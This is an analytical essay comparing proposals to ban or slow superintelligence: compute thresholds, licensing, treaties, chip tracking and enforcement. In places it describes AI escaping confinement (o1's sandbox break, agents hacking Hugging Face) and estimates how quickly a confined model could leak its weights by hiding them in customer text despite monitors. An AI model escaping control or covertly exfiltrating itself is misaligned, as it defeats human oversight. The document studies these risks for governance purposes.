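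The third prohibition is on AI that can break out of its environment. Miotti's example was OpenAI's o1 model, which was given a broken hacking exercise in 2024. It gained control of the system hosting the exercise, started a new copy of the exercise and solved that instead. Miotti noted that it had escaped one level of confinement but not the others. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 went much further. The rule forbids the ability to escape as well as the act, so anyone developing a model that is very good at hacking would find it difficult to comply.

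Finally, the plan forbids "unbounded" AI, meaning AI whose developer cannot show in advance what it won't be able to do. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, passes easily because it can do nothing else. The developer of a general model would need a safety case, a documented argument that the model won't use a dangerous capability. Miotti thinks developers could make such a case, for example by leaving all chemistry out of the training data. But he says people can still be discovering a model's abilities a year after its release, which suggests that few of today's general models could meet the standard. He nevertheless expects a society without superintelligence to automate the vast majority of labour. Under this rule, that could happen only if somebody soon finds a way to make general AI predictable.

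### Licences and regulators

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes that national governments introduce three licences. Developers would need the first to train a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and would have to submit plans for managing risks and shutting the system down. Data centres and cloud companies would need the second to operate more than 10¹⁷ FLOP per second of computing power, and would have to track their hardware and know who their customers were. People building on a licensed model would need the third, which they would get automatically if they added no significant capability.

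The second licence applies to fairly small sites. About 100 H100s can perform 10¹⁷ operations a second at full speed. At a more realistic 40 per cent of that speed, they would take almost eight years to perform 10²⁵ operations. The regulator would therefore know about a data centre long before it could complete a run above the training threshold on its own.

The training threshold can't work on its own for 20 years. Even if algorithms improved only 1.6-fold a year, a capability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today would take less than 10²¹ by the end of that period, which a single H100 could perform in a month. This is presumably why the four prohibitions apply to models of any size.

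An AI Safety Board, advised by scientists, would set the thresholds and could order a model to be shut down. If a developer breached the prohibitions, the regulator could withdraw licences, delete systems and pursue criminal charges. In extreme cases, *A Narrow Path* would let regulators dissolve a company and auction its assets. These powers are strong enough to deter a large developer, but they depend on a regulator that can resist political pressure when the developer is a national champion.

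### Reasons for a country to join

In Phase 1, an International AI Safety Commission would do for AI roughly what the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear material. It would track the world's computing power and check that countries enforced the prohibitions. Miotti also wants to cap the size of any single data centre, so that training an illegal model would take a predictable amount of time, equal to the compute the model needs divided by the speed of the site. Training a model the size of Grok 4 would take about five months on 100,000 H100s and about four years on 10,000. A developer could evade the cap by linking several sites over the internet, but Miotti thinks this would be inefficient and that sanctions could deter it.

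States would also share a laboratory called GUARD, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development. It could do more advanced research than private companies, under the kind of security governments use for military secrets. It would give member states whatever it had proved safe.

GUARD is the main positive reason to join, and it may not be enough. The interviewer asked why Nigeria should sign if its economy might grow faster outside the agreement. Miotti answered that Nigeria would protect itself from extinction and gain access to GUARD's discoveries. But he added that people could turn the most powerful discoveries into weapons, so GUARD might release some of them only to member governments. Nigeria would give up a known opportunity for benefits that nobody can yet describe, and it would have to do so before GUARD exists, because the prohibitions belong to Phase 0 and GUARD to Phase 1.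 GUARD would also carry the risks of centralisation that Forethought warns about, because it would be a single laboratory with better AI than anyone else.

In June 2025, ControlAI and Apart Research, which runs short research competitions, invited outsiders to look for flaws in *A Narrow Path*. One entrant, Gideon Daniel Giftson T, examined all six of the plan's policies. Longterm Wiki's *Red Teaming A Narrow Path* reproduces the summary, which lists vague definitions, technically unsound rules on capabilities, unfair licensing, no preparation for rare and extreme events, and too few incentives for states to sign. A reviewer agreed about the incentives and also highlighted sandbagging. Giftson proposed oversight of chips from the factory onwards and a moratorium on all general AI until the tools for analysing it catch up, but did not think even these would guarantee 20 years without superintelligence.

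Another entrant asked how the plan would work in China. Chinese regulators answer to the Communist Party, so they can't have the independence the plan requires. Local officials might protect an AI company that brought growth and prestige, as officials in Hebei and Shandong once protected polluting factories by under-reporting emissions and disabling air monitors. A company might also train several models below the licensing threshold and merge them into a more capable one. Once China could make its own advanced chips, it would have less to lose by leaving the treaty.

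The entry's suggested remedy is sensible. International inspectors already visit China's civil nuclear plants alongside Chinese agencies that are competent but not independent. An AI treaty could copy this arrangement and rely on outsiders' ability to check the facts. The merging loophole would mostly close if the law counted the total compute used for all the parts.

These pieces were written quickly for a competition, and nobody tested the plan with a real government. They still show how hard it would be to please everyone. Giftson wanted a stricter plan, while starship006 thought the existing one was already too demanding.

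### From a plan to a campaign

ControlAI followed its proposals with *The Direct Institutional Plan*, a campaign to take them to politicians one at a time. The plan is to design policies against superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it, then inform every relevant person in the democratic process and ask them to take a position. Anyone can take part without joining ControlAI. The campaign starts with national laws because each country that acts makes the others more likely to follow, until enough agree to write a treaty.

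In a British pilot, more than 20 members of Parliament's two houses publicly supported the campaign within three months. ControlAI says this was more than one in three of those it had briefed. *The Guardian* reported in December 2025 that the number of supporters had passed 100, out of roughly 1,450 members.

This is good evidence that politicians will listen. A success rate of one in three is remarkable for such an alarming message, although politicians who accept a briefing on extinction are probably more open to it than those who don't. But supporters endorsed something milder than what *A Narrow Path* proposes. They recognised the risk of extinction and called for binding rules on the most powerful AI, but a licensing law with no prohibition would meet that demand. The international commitments of autumn 2026 did not go even that far.

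### MIRI's draft agreement

ControlAI would start with national laws and build up from there, whereas MIRI starts with the treaty, which relies mainly on two compute thresholds. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an earlier draft that Miotti helped write, also had two: a Moratorium Threshold, which no state could exceed, and a Danger Threshold for regulation.

Scher and colleagues would prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. A related text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, begins with a duty not to develop superintelligence "by any means". That duty would also cover a method that needed hardly any compute.

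Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at 40 per cent of full speed, they would take five years to perform 10²⁴ operations but less than three weeks to perform 10²². The rule therefore protects the ban at 10²⁴ quite well, but someone with an unmonitored cluster could easily exceed the lower threshold of 10²² without permission.

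A declared facility with 100,000 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in about seven hours, so weekly inspections would be too infrequent. Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have continuous physical access at first, mainly to tell whether chips are running an existing model or training a new one. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later do some of this monitoring, which would allow more uses of the chips with fewer visits.

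To find the chips, police and intelligence agencies would combine sales records, mandatory reporting, power consumption data, tips from whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Scher and colleagues reject a system based on voluntary declarations because China and the United States would each assume the other was hiding chips. The search would include old chips even after new ones far outnumbered them because, as Barnett also argues, the absolute number of chips matters more than their share of the total.

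The proposal estimates that if the United States paused alone, it would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China paused together without restraining other countries, they might gain a couple of years. The agreement therefore has to become global, although it would begin with those two countries. Other countries would get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses if they joined, and might face sanctions if they didn't.

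The Non-Proliferation Treaty, with 191 parties, is the obvious model for a nearly universal agreement, but it let the existing nuclear powers keep their bombs. MIRI's agreement would require the most from the countries that are ahead in AI, which makes it fairer to the others but harder for the US and Chinese governments to accept. Scher and colleagues concede that neither government is worried enough to agree yet.

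They therefore suggest adopting it in stages, beginning with transparency and measures to build trust. The US-China channel for AI incidents could count as an early step. However, they think their agreement would be technically sufficient if it began today, and expect that to become less true as AI improves. A government that spent five years on the preliminary stages might need a stricter agreement than the one it had prepared.

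### Limits on research

The research limits are the most controversial part of the draft, and Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea". They argue for an exception here because better algorithms would otherwise undo the limits on compute. Steady progress might eventually make ordinary home computers dangerous. A sudden advance could be worse because there would be little warning. The transformer, for example, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of normal progress, according to a study they cite.

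States would ban research that advances general AI or makes cheating easier to hide, while exempting narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so inspectors could interview many of them. Inspectors would also check that anyone training a medium-sized model used only approved methods, since a new method would be evidence of banned research.

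This would affect universities as well as large companies. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, a run of 10²² FLOP costs about $14,000, which an ordinary research grant could cover. A doctoral student with a new idea for training a model at that scale would need official approval for both the idea and the run.

Governments have restricted knowledge before, with mixed results. In 1979 the American government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. A judge blocked the article, but the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. The case shows that a democracy can try to suppress dangerous ideas, but that the attempt easily fails once several people have them.

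Safety research and capabilities research also overlap, which makes a ban more difficult. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the ones they prefer, began partly as safety research. It then helped make chatbots good enough to sell. A cautious inspector might have banned it. A ban meant to give safety researchers time could therefore block some of the discoveries that would allow the ban to end, unless the list of approved methods grew quickly.

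Scher and colleagues are probably right that a halt lasting decades needs some limits on research. A halt of a few years could go without most of these limits if its compute threshold had a wide enough margin. This is a strong reason to prefer a shorter halt if one would be enough.

### Enforcement by force

If a state outside the agreement tried to build superintelligence, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions. They could then "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project by other means, including cyberattacks and, presumably, air strikes. MIRI's researchers called a strategy of mutual sabotage reckless, but their own agreement also includes a threat of sabotage if milder measures fail. Under theirs, though, members would have agreed on the rules beforehand, and a state could avoid an attack by accepting inspections.

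Such attacks may backfire. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has argued that this pushed Iraq into a larger and more secret weapons programme. Bombing an AI project might not stop it for good, because the researchers could survive and the weights might already be stored elsewhere.

Force is also least useful against the countries that matter most. Bombing a data centre in China or the United States would risk nuclear war, and Miotti, who thinks the alternative to cooperation is war, calls forcing a nuclear power "quite tricky". If either country cheated, the other might have to tolerate it or abandon the agreement. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders could weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of building superintelligence themselves.

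The threat is more credible if a state that cheats needs a long time to succeed. The agreement leaves chips in use, so a state that expels the inspectors could start training immediately. If members dismantled their chips and chip factories, rebuilding might take a decade or more. MIRI chose to keep the chips so that people could keep using existing AI. That makes the agreement easier to accept, but it leaves much less time to respond peacefully to a violation.

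### Aguirre's case for tools

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), by a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, focuses more on what people should build instead. It defines AGI by three properties: autonomy (acting independently), generality (handling many kinds of task) and intelligence (doing tasks well). The danger comes from combining all three at or above the level of the best humans. A system with only one or two can be a useful tool.

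AlphaFold is extremely capable but narrow and not autonomous. A self-driving car is autonomous but can only drive. A chatbot that only answers questions, on any subject, is general and capable but has little autonomy. On this view, society could have most of the medical and scientific benefits of AI without creating something that could replace people wholesale.

The distinction explains the danger better than a single scale of intelligence does, but it is hard to write into law because autonomy is easy to add to a model. The same model can answer one question at a time or, with some extra software, work unattended for a day. By late 2026 many people were letting general models work unattended. Aguirre would require developers to make systems more controllable as they become more capable, which helps only if users who want to remove the controls cannot do so.

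The essay's example of how to "close the gates" limits training to 10²⁷ FLOP and inference to 10²⁰ FLOP per second. The inference limit is unusual, since the other two plans mostly control training. It is meant to stop AI from operating too quickly for people to supervise. About 100,000 H100s running at full speed would reach it.

That limit is very high. Suppose a model uses a trillion weights to produce each fragment of a word, which takes about two trillion operations, and 700 agents each produce 100 fragments a second. Together they would use 1.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, or 0.14 per cent of the limit. A swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face would therefore have been within the speed limit, even if reading its inputs took a hundred times as much computation as writing. The cap would restrain a superintelligence that needed a whole data centre to think, but would do little to restrain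 many agents that each use much less computation and work together.

The US government would begin by asking companies to stop any training run that might exceed the limit. The request would cover firms based in the United States, doing business there or using chips made there. American officials would then urge other countries to do the same, and warn that the pause might end if they refused. This could start much sooner than a treaty. But the threat to resume would work only on governments that feared American AI more than they wanted their own.

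Later, special chips could enforce the limits. A chip might need a new digital permit after every block of work, so that withholding the permit would switch the model off. Chips could also limit a model's speed, or produce cryptographic proof of how it was trained. Aguirre thinks this is feasible because so few companies make AI chips. Scher and colleagues are more sceptical about remote checks, which are still at an early stage. The owner of an untracked chip could refuse to install the new software. So hardware permits might work well for new chips in declared sites, but they don't remove the need to search for old ones.

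Aguirre also proposes a financial incentive. Developers of highly autonomous, general and capable AI would face strict liability, so they would pay for any harm it caused even if they had been careful. Developers of weaker or more controllable systems would have some protection from liability. This difference can push companies towards building tools, as long as the harm is small enough for them to pay for. No company could pay for human extinction, so the caps have to address that risk.

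### Why the compute limits differ a thousandfold

| | *A Narrow Path* | MIRI's agreement | *Keep the Future Human* |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it bans | Superintelligence, AIs improving AIs, AI that can break out, unbounded AI | Superintelligence, large training runs, research towards it | AI that is autonomous, general and smarter than humans |
| Threshold | Licence above 10²⁵ FLOP | Ban above 10²⁴, monitoring above 10²² | Ban above 10²⁷, plus 10²⁰ FLOP per second for inference |
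| Who enforces it | National regulators, then an international commission | A coalition led by the US and China | The US government first, then others, with help from chips |
| How long it lasts | At least 20 years | As long as necessary, perhaps decades | No fixed term |
| What ends it | No set test; the plan calls for a mature science of intelligence | Proven alignment methods and other safeguards | A deliberate decision by humanity |

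The limits differ mainly because the plans rest on different guesses about where danger begins. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody knows how large a training run must be to be dangerous, and that setting the limit too high could be fatal. They also expect algorithms to improve before any agreement takes effect, so they set their initial limit below the level of 2025's models. The limit in *Keep the Future Human* is twice the size of the largest known training run, Grok 4's. It would have let companies continue what they were doing in 2025 but stopped them from going much further.

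The figures below assume that H100s run at 40 per cent of full speed and rent for $2 an hour.

| Limit on training | H100s needed to reach it in a year | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP (MIRI, monitoring) | 1 | $14,000 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP (MIRI, ban) | 80 | $1.4 million |
| 10²⁵ FLOP (ControlAI, licence) | 800 | $14 million |
| 10²⁷ FLOP (Aguirre, ban) | 80,000 | $1.4 billion |

A government enforcing the highest limit could focus on a few dozen enormous buildings and a handful of rich companies. To enforce MIRI's low limit, it would have to find clusters that fit in one room, and thousands of businesses could afford to break the rule. The low limit is the main reason MIRI's agreement needs such thorough inspection.

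In return, the lower limit would last much longer. If a dangerous model would take 10²⁸ FLOP to train today and efficiency improved threefold a year, the limit of 10²⁷ would fail after about two years and the limit of 10²⁴ after more than eight.

The next table applies the three training limits to some existing models. The figures for DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B are Epoch AI estimates that Scher and colleagues cite.

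| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | MIRI | ControlAI | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10²³ | Approval needed | No licence | Below the cap |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 4 × 10²⁴ | Banned | No licence | Below the cap |
| gpt-oss-120B (2025) | 5 × 10²⁴ | Banned | No licence | Below the cap |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 4 × 10²⁵ | Banned | Licence | Below the cap |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | Banned | Licence | Below the cap |

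"Banned" here means that nobody could train such a model again. Under MIRI's agreement, people could keep using existing models, so a business would still have its current model when the agreement took effect but would not get its next one.

Developers have not published comparable figures for the leading models of 2026. If frontier training compute kept growing four to five times a year after Grok 4, the largest runs would have passed 10²⁷ FLOP around the start of 2026. The limit that looked lenient when Aguirre wrote would then forbid the largest new training runs. But a developer using 2026 algorithms could still build a model considerably better than Grok 4 within the limit, so it would no longer hold AI at the level of early 2025.

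The high limit is the better tradeoff for a government that mainly wants to slow the largest companies while it learns more, but it is a poor choice for a ban that must last for decades. The low limit suits such a ban, though it requires much more intrusive enforcement.

### Deciding when the ban can end

None of the plans includes an agreed test for lifting the ban. Scher and colleagues suggest several possible conditions: a field of alignment research with years of success, a consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. Governments might also want to deal with unemployment or concentrated power first. Aguirre wants humanity as a whole to decide, once it has enough scientific understanding and capacity to govern, but no procedure exists for making such a decision. In October 2025 the Future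 of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition until there was broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support, but it did not specify how much consensus or support would be enough.

The hardest condition to test is whether an alignment method would work on a superintelligence, because researchers cannot try the method on one without building one. They would have to rely on weaker systems. These could include existing models, which are larger than any the agreement would let them train, but a method that works on those models might fail on a system that understands the tests better than the researchers do.

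Passing repeated tests would be evidence that a method works, though weaker evidence than it might seem. A flawed method with an even chance of passing each test would pass ten independent tests only about once in a thousand attempts, but it could pass all ten if they shared a blind spot.

Miotti's science of intelligence suggests a more useful test, in which researchers publish a forecast of what a model will be able to do and how it might fail before they train it, and outsiders check the result. Engineers similarly calculate how much weight a bridge can carry before anyone drives over it. A long run of accurate forecasts on gradually more capable models would be good evidence that people understood what they were building. Governments would have to permit those models, so the test would require a ban that loosens in steps.

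Politics could keep a ban in place after the science was ready. If the United States and China both had to agree to lift the ban, either could refuse, perhaps because the other would benefit more. The ban could also end too early if a government that had spent years watching a rival for signs of cheating persuaded itself that the tests were good enough.

Scher and colleagues accept that a five-year pause might substantially reduce the risk, but they prepare for a much longer one because nobody knows how hard alignment is, and leaders could always end the pause early. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a 2025 talk on the proposal, contrasts this with plans to race ahead of China, which might leave only a couple of months to solve every safety problem. Some researchers hope to shorten the pause by having AI do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues reply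 that early AGI may not be capable enough to solve the problem, and that even if it is, people may not be able to trust its answers.

Uncertainty about alignment is a good reason to make a long halt possible, but a weaker reason to leave its end undefined, because states are more likely to accept a ban and keep to it if they know what would end it. Negotiators do not need to know how to align a superintelligence to agree in advance on some terms for ending the ban, such as who runs the tests, how many members must accept the results and what happens if they disagree.

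## Plans that slow development without stopping it

Some people who fear superintelligence would rather keep developing AI slowly, under supervision, than ban it and argue later about how to lift the ban. Two sets of proposals from 2026 take this approach. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July, begins with a deal between the United States and China. Dario Amodei's proposals, which followed in the autumn, begin with what one company can do by itself.

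### A recommendation in the form of a story

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. Its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, ended in either extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. *AI 2040* describes how the world might avoid both. Kokotajlo and five co-authors call their recommended policy Plan A and compare it with four alternatives, including a complete halt (Plan S).

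*AI 2040* describes, year by year, what its authors predict would happen if governments adopted Plan A, though they don't expect governments to adopt it. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander, who contributed some of the text, explains that the story assumes Americans make only good decisions, while everybody else behaves naturally and cheats when that benefits them.

Proponents of "scenario scrutiny" believe that most AI policies would fail it, meaning that anyone who tried to write a detailed and plausible story of such a policy succeeding would run into trouble. Writing such a story is a good way to find gaps. A policy paper can recommend "international verification" without giving details, but someone writing a story set in 2031 has to decide who inspects which building, and what happens to the chips if a government expels the inspectors.

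The method can't show how likely a plan is to succeed. Each added detail makes a story more vivid but less probable, because more things have to happen exactly as told. Leaving out surprises doesn't help, since a decade without unlikely events would itself be very unlikely, as Mowshowitz notes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. The story also assumes a wise American government, so it can't test whether a real one would sign the deal. A single story can't show that rival plans are worse, either. In *Plan A*, a list of further work, co-author Larsen (2026) asks for competing plans in the same format, which would allow a fairer comparison.

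### How superintelligence moves from 2030 to 2040

Without decisive action by the two governments, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 in the authors' story. Plan A delays it by ten years.

| When | What happens under Plan A |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The United States and China agree to avoid a race |
| Around 2030 | They declare their chips and pause all new training |
| Early 2030s | Companies resume training under a ceiling on capabilities, which both governments raise together |
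| Mid-2030s | Development stops at about the level of the best human experts |
| 2040 | Governments hand some final powers to aligned AI, and superintelligence follows |

China signs because its leaders also fear losing control and, since they are behind, an enforced tie would suit them. One reader objected that a deal could be good for China but bad for Xi Jinping and his circle, who would lose power relative to their own citizens. Another replied that losing the race to the United States would put them in even greater danger. That reply is strong if China's leaders expect superintelligence soon, but the same reader thought Beijing still sees AI as just one more important technology.

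Other countries follow the rules in return for access to the AI, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth.

About half of the time that Plan A adds comes once AI has reached the level of top human experts. Without the plan, AI is projected to go from there to superintelligence in about two months. Under the plan, governments hold it at that level for around five years while vast numbers of expert-level AIs work on alignment. This resembles Bostrom's advice to pause late, except that it needs an international agreement years earlier.

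The AIs doing this work might not be aligned themselves, so the plan relies on confining them. Guards search everyone who enters or leaves the data centres. AIs from rival companies and countries watch each system and report anything suspicious to people. Alexander writes that sending out a model's weights would take decades because the connections to the outside are so slow.

That last safeguard is harder to achieve than it sounds, because the same AIs also serve customers. Suppose a model's weights take up ten terabytes and a data centre sends each of a million customers 100 word fragments a second, at two bytes a fragment. If the model could hide its weights in that text, they would all leak in 14 hours. To make the leak take more than 15 years, the monitors would have to catch all but about one part in 10,000 of the hidden information.

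The handover in 2040 is also a large step. Humans would still run ordinary policy, but an aligned AI could, for example, refuse an order to launch nuclear missiles, and governments could not easily take that power back. Alexander adds that superintelligence need not follow immediately, and that if the AIs ask to wait until 2100 to be sure it is safe, they should be allowed to.

### Finding and watching the chips

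The deal has to work even if each side expects the other to cheat. The two governments would first take joint control of new chips at the few factories that make them. They would then locate existing chips, using customer records to find those outside the giant data centres. Finally, they would move nearly all chips into licensed sites that each side's auditors could enter.

By the paper's estimate, this would account for 98.5 per cent of existing chips. But customer records are least reliable for smuggled chips, which made up about a third of China's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's median estimate. The 98.5 per cent figure therefore depends heavily on the Chinese government's willingness to find them.

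A small percentage can also be a lot of chips. On the same figures, China had the equivalent of roughly two million H100s at the end of 2025, and 1.5 per cent of that is 30,000. That many H100s could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about 16 months. If China's stock grew 3.3-fold a year for three more years, the hidden 1.5 per cent would be equivalent to over a million H100s.

The authors reply that a secret project would have to both stay hidden and advance fast enough to matter. They put the chance of this at less than 10 per cent in their scenario, and think a hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. One reader objected that China would benefit from a secret project even if it failed, because the deal would slow America down. But China would also get that benefit by honouring the deal, so it is a reason to join rather than an extra reason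 to cheat.

*AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* raises the more serious problem that, by the AI Futures Project's own assessment, many of the necessary monitoring systems don't exist yet and core work on them is off track or hasn't begun. Alexander expects the technology to take one or two years to prepare. Both could be right if governments fund the work heavily, but a deal in 2029 would then need that funding by about 2027. The same critique adds that even perfect monitoring can't give a state a reason to stay in the deal after its leaders or relative power have changed.

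### Open research and many developers

Inside the licensed data centres, Plan A requires "total research transparency". *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) roughly defines this as letting everyone see anything that any AI researcher can see and run any experiment that any researcher can run. Governments can then see what others are doing and negotiate a ban on whatever frightens them. The weights of frontier models stay private, because a covert project could use them and terrorists could strip out the models' safeguards.

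Sharing discoveries would help dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, so no small group would control the only superintelligence. It would also make algorithmic research less profitable, since competitors could copy every improvement. The plan aims for this so that AI will improve mainly through more compute, because governments can count chips and, if necessary, destroy them, but can't recall an idea.

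Some readers thought openness would backfire. One argued that researchers would sooner or later publish a method efficient enough to run superintelligence on modest hardware, and proposed security clearances and criminal penalties for spreading such knowledge. The reply was that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe. Another commenter pointed out that if only Washington and Beijing knew of the method, either could use it without the other finding out. Publication gives early warning of a dangerous idea but also spreads it, so whether to publish depends largely on whether using the idea requires a large data centre.

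Another reader doubted that governments could act on what they saw. The reader imagined an Indian company publishing a vague paper on a new training method. American regulators, who are also handling complaints about bias and an ocean data centre that harms fish, take months to respond. By then other companies have copied the method, and tests suggest it makes models more deceptive. The reader expected such a system to slow algorithmic progress by no more than a factor of two. If so, the deal would slow development mainly by limiting the use of chips.

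### Data centres as hostages

To discourage either side from leaving the deal, the plan uses a threat that the authors call "mutually assured compute destruction". China builds its new data centres in Canada, and the United States builds its own in Mongolia. If the deal collapses, American forces can quickly reach the Chinese sites, and China would destroy its chips to keep them out of American hands. The same applies in reverse in Mongolia. Neither side could then use the new hardware to restart the race. (Mongolia's power stations can generate only around 2 gigawatts, so the Americans would have to build more of those first.)

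This is close to the deterrence strategy of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, but here the states agree beforehand to make themselves vulnerable. That removes much of the uncertainty about whether sabotage would succeed, but it doesn't help with smaller disputes. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes the plan for having no procedure to settle disputes before someone destroys the most valuable part of the world economy, and compares the result to a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis. An arbitration panel and a scale of smaller penalties could fill the gap. Deterrence needs them because a threat of such destruction isn't credible as a response to a minor violation, such as a late report.

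Davidson makes a different objection in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, which is that the plan would build up the means for a faster intelligence explosion. By the late 2030s the world would have far more chips than in 2030, a library of algorithms that are public but banned, and many more organisations able to use both. Davidson compares this to a group that stops a fire at the city gates and then fills the city with wooden buildings to study the fire. Forethought's version of the essay discusses how bad it would be to make the intelligence explosion ten times faster. A last stage that would take two months by default would then take about six days.

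Larsen accepts much of this. He argues that building more data centres is wise only if covert projects are a serious danger and both monitoring and the mutual threat are reliable. This makes Plan A more fragile than a halt, because if the threat failed, the world could be worse off than if nobody had built the data centres. The threat also covers only hardware, so the banned algorithms would survive if the data centres were blown up.

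### Growth and jobs in the 2030s

Although Plan A is a slowdown, the world in the scenario still changes enormously. The AI Futures Project projects that world output will grow roughly 200-fold during the 2030s, an average of 70 per cent a year. At 3 per cent a year, the same growth would take about 180 years. In 2027, 62 per cent of American adults have jobs, but by the mid-2030s only 8 per cent of Americans do paid work.

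The government makes up for lost wages with a citizen's dividend linked to the amount of computing power. Alexander puts the dividend at $25,000 a person in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. Paying $1.6 million each to 340 million people would cost about $540 trillion a year, more than 15 times what the United States now produces.

The figures assume that AI systems as good as the best experts direct robots that build more robots, with few delays for mines, power lines or planning permission. *Executive summary*, a reader's admiring overview, suggests more explanation of the robotics forecasts and of what happens if AI improves more slowly than the authors expect. Jobs could disappear without anything like 200-fold growth, but then there would be much less money for the dividend.

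Alexander uses these numbers to answer people who think a slowdown would sacrifice too much, arguing that even the slow path would cure cancer by 2035. That is persuasive if the model is roughly right. But in that case most people would live on a government payment, with no labour to withhold if the government mistreated them. Fast growth could also start another race. If America's economy grew by 150 per cent a year and China's by 100 per cent, the ratio of America's economy to China's would rise ninefold in a decade. In the scenario, governments therefore restrict AI-driven growth to special zones that all parties monitor.

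### Why the authors prefer this to a halt

The main argument against Plan S is that treaties end. Alexander notes that Russia and the United States limited their nuclear arsenals for decades, but Russia suspended the last agreement in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. If a halt collapsed in the same way, the race would resume and the delay would have achieved little.

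The length of an agreement greatly affects its chance of lasting to the end. If an agreement has a 5 per cent chance of collapsing each year, it has a 57 per cent chance of lasting the 11 years from 2029 to 2040, but only a 21 per cent chance of lasting 30 years. If the yearly risk is 10 per cent, the chances are 31 and 4 per cent. Plan A looks better than a long halt by this measure, but it is still far from safe.

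Two other reasons favour finishing within a decade or two. A hidden project gets closer to success every year, and better chips and algorithms eventually let people train dangerous models on ordinary university hardware. The paper expresses uncertainty, and says that people should prefer Plan S if they expect the deal to be stable, or if they think the added danger from more capable AI would outweigh its help with safety research. It argues that the best versions of Plan S start by stopping development and resume it after several years of planning, which is not very different from Plan A.

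Several readers asked why governments with enough political will for Plan A would not dismantle the chip industry instead. One, commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement, proposed destroying many of the existing chips, the factories, and the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Rebuilding them might take 10 to 20 years, so if the agreement collapsed, diplomats would have time to revive it before anyone could train a frontier model.

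This is a good answer to the argument that treaties end, because the halt would outlast the treaty. Kokotajlo's group conceded that the idea might be as good as Plan A or better. The group worried most that a secret project with 100,000 chips, which would matter little in a world full of legal AI, might be decisive in a world without any. Better algorithms could bring such a project close to superintelligence while official negotiations dragged on. The reader replied that chips wear out after about five years, that spies would probably discover the project, and that a secret superintelligence would still need to build visible factories and weapons.

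A milder suggestion, "Plan A*", would let algorithms improve but tightly restrict the supply of compute. Its proponent thought this alone could gain 15 to 30 years. Both sides believe that hardware is easier to control than ideas. One side concludes that progress should come from hardware, so that governments can reverse it, while its critics conclude that there should be less hardware. The critics' approach seems safer if the deal collapses, and the other seems safer if someone runs a hidden project, so the choice depends largely on which is more likely.

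### Amodei's three steps

Amodei's first essay, from September 2026, proposes less than either plan. He uses "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and that outsiders confirm they have done so. It does not mean halting training.

The first of the three steps is embedded evaluators. Each frontier company would give an outside team ongoing access similar to that of its own employees. The evaluators would check that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. This improves on testing a model just before release, when a dangerous system may already have been running inside the company for months.

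In the second step, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. In the third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. The steps don't have to happen strictly in order.

Amodei compares the evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside large banks. Unlike the evaluators, bank supervisors have legal powers, and a bank can't dismiss them. Even so, Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors when it failed in 2023. An evaluator who depends on a company's invitation can see a problem but can't make anyone fix it. The evaluator may also be unable to tell the public much about it, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's October assessment showed.

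The opposite objection to coordination among democracies is that it includes too few countries. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies*, which responds to an earlier Amodei essay, argues that risks on this scale require a United Nations process open to all states. Amodei's third step partly answers this objection. A small group can agree on standards sooner, but those standards won't restrain a Chinese developer.

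### Five principles for a law

In November, Amodei outlined possible American legislation that would require developers to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits meant to keep companies from reaching full recursive self-improvement, and pace frontier development more generally.

Very few of these measures are binding so far. Anthropic's evaluators have started work under a voluntary commitment. The company's other measures are voluntary first steps that it hopes to formalise, and the White House Accord only encourages similar ones. The main exception is risk assessment. SB 53, a 2025 California law, requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

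The speed limit would be the biggest change and the hardest to put into law. *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project's response to an open letter from over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies, describes four ways the US government could set one.

| Rule | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Pause: companies use all their compute to serve customers | Companies can stockpile training data for later |
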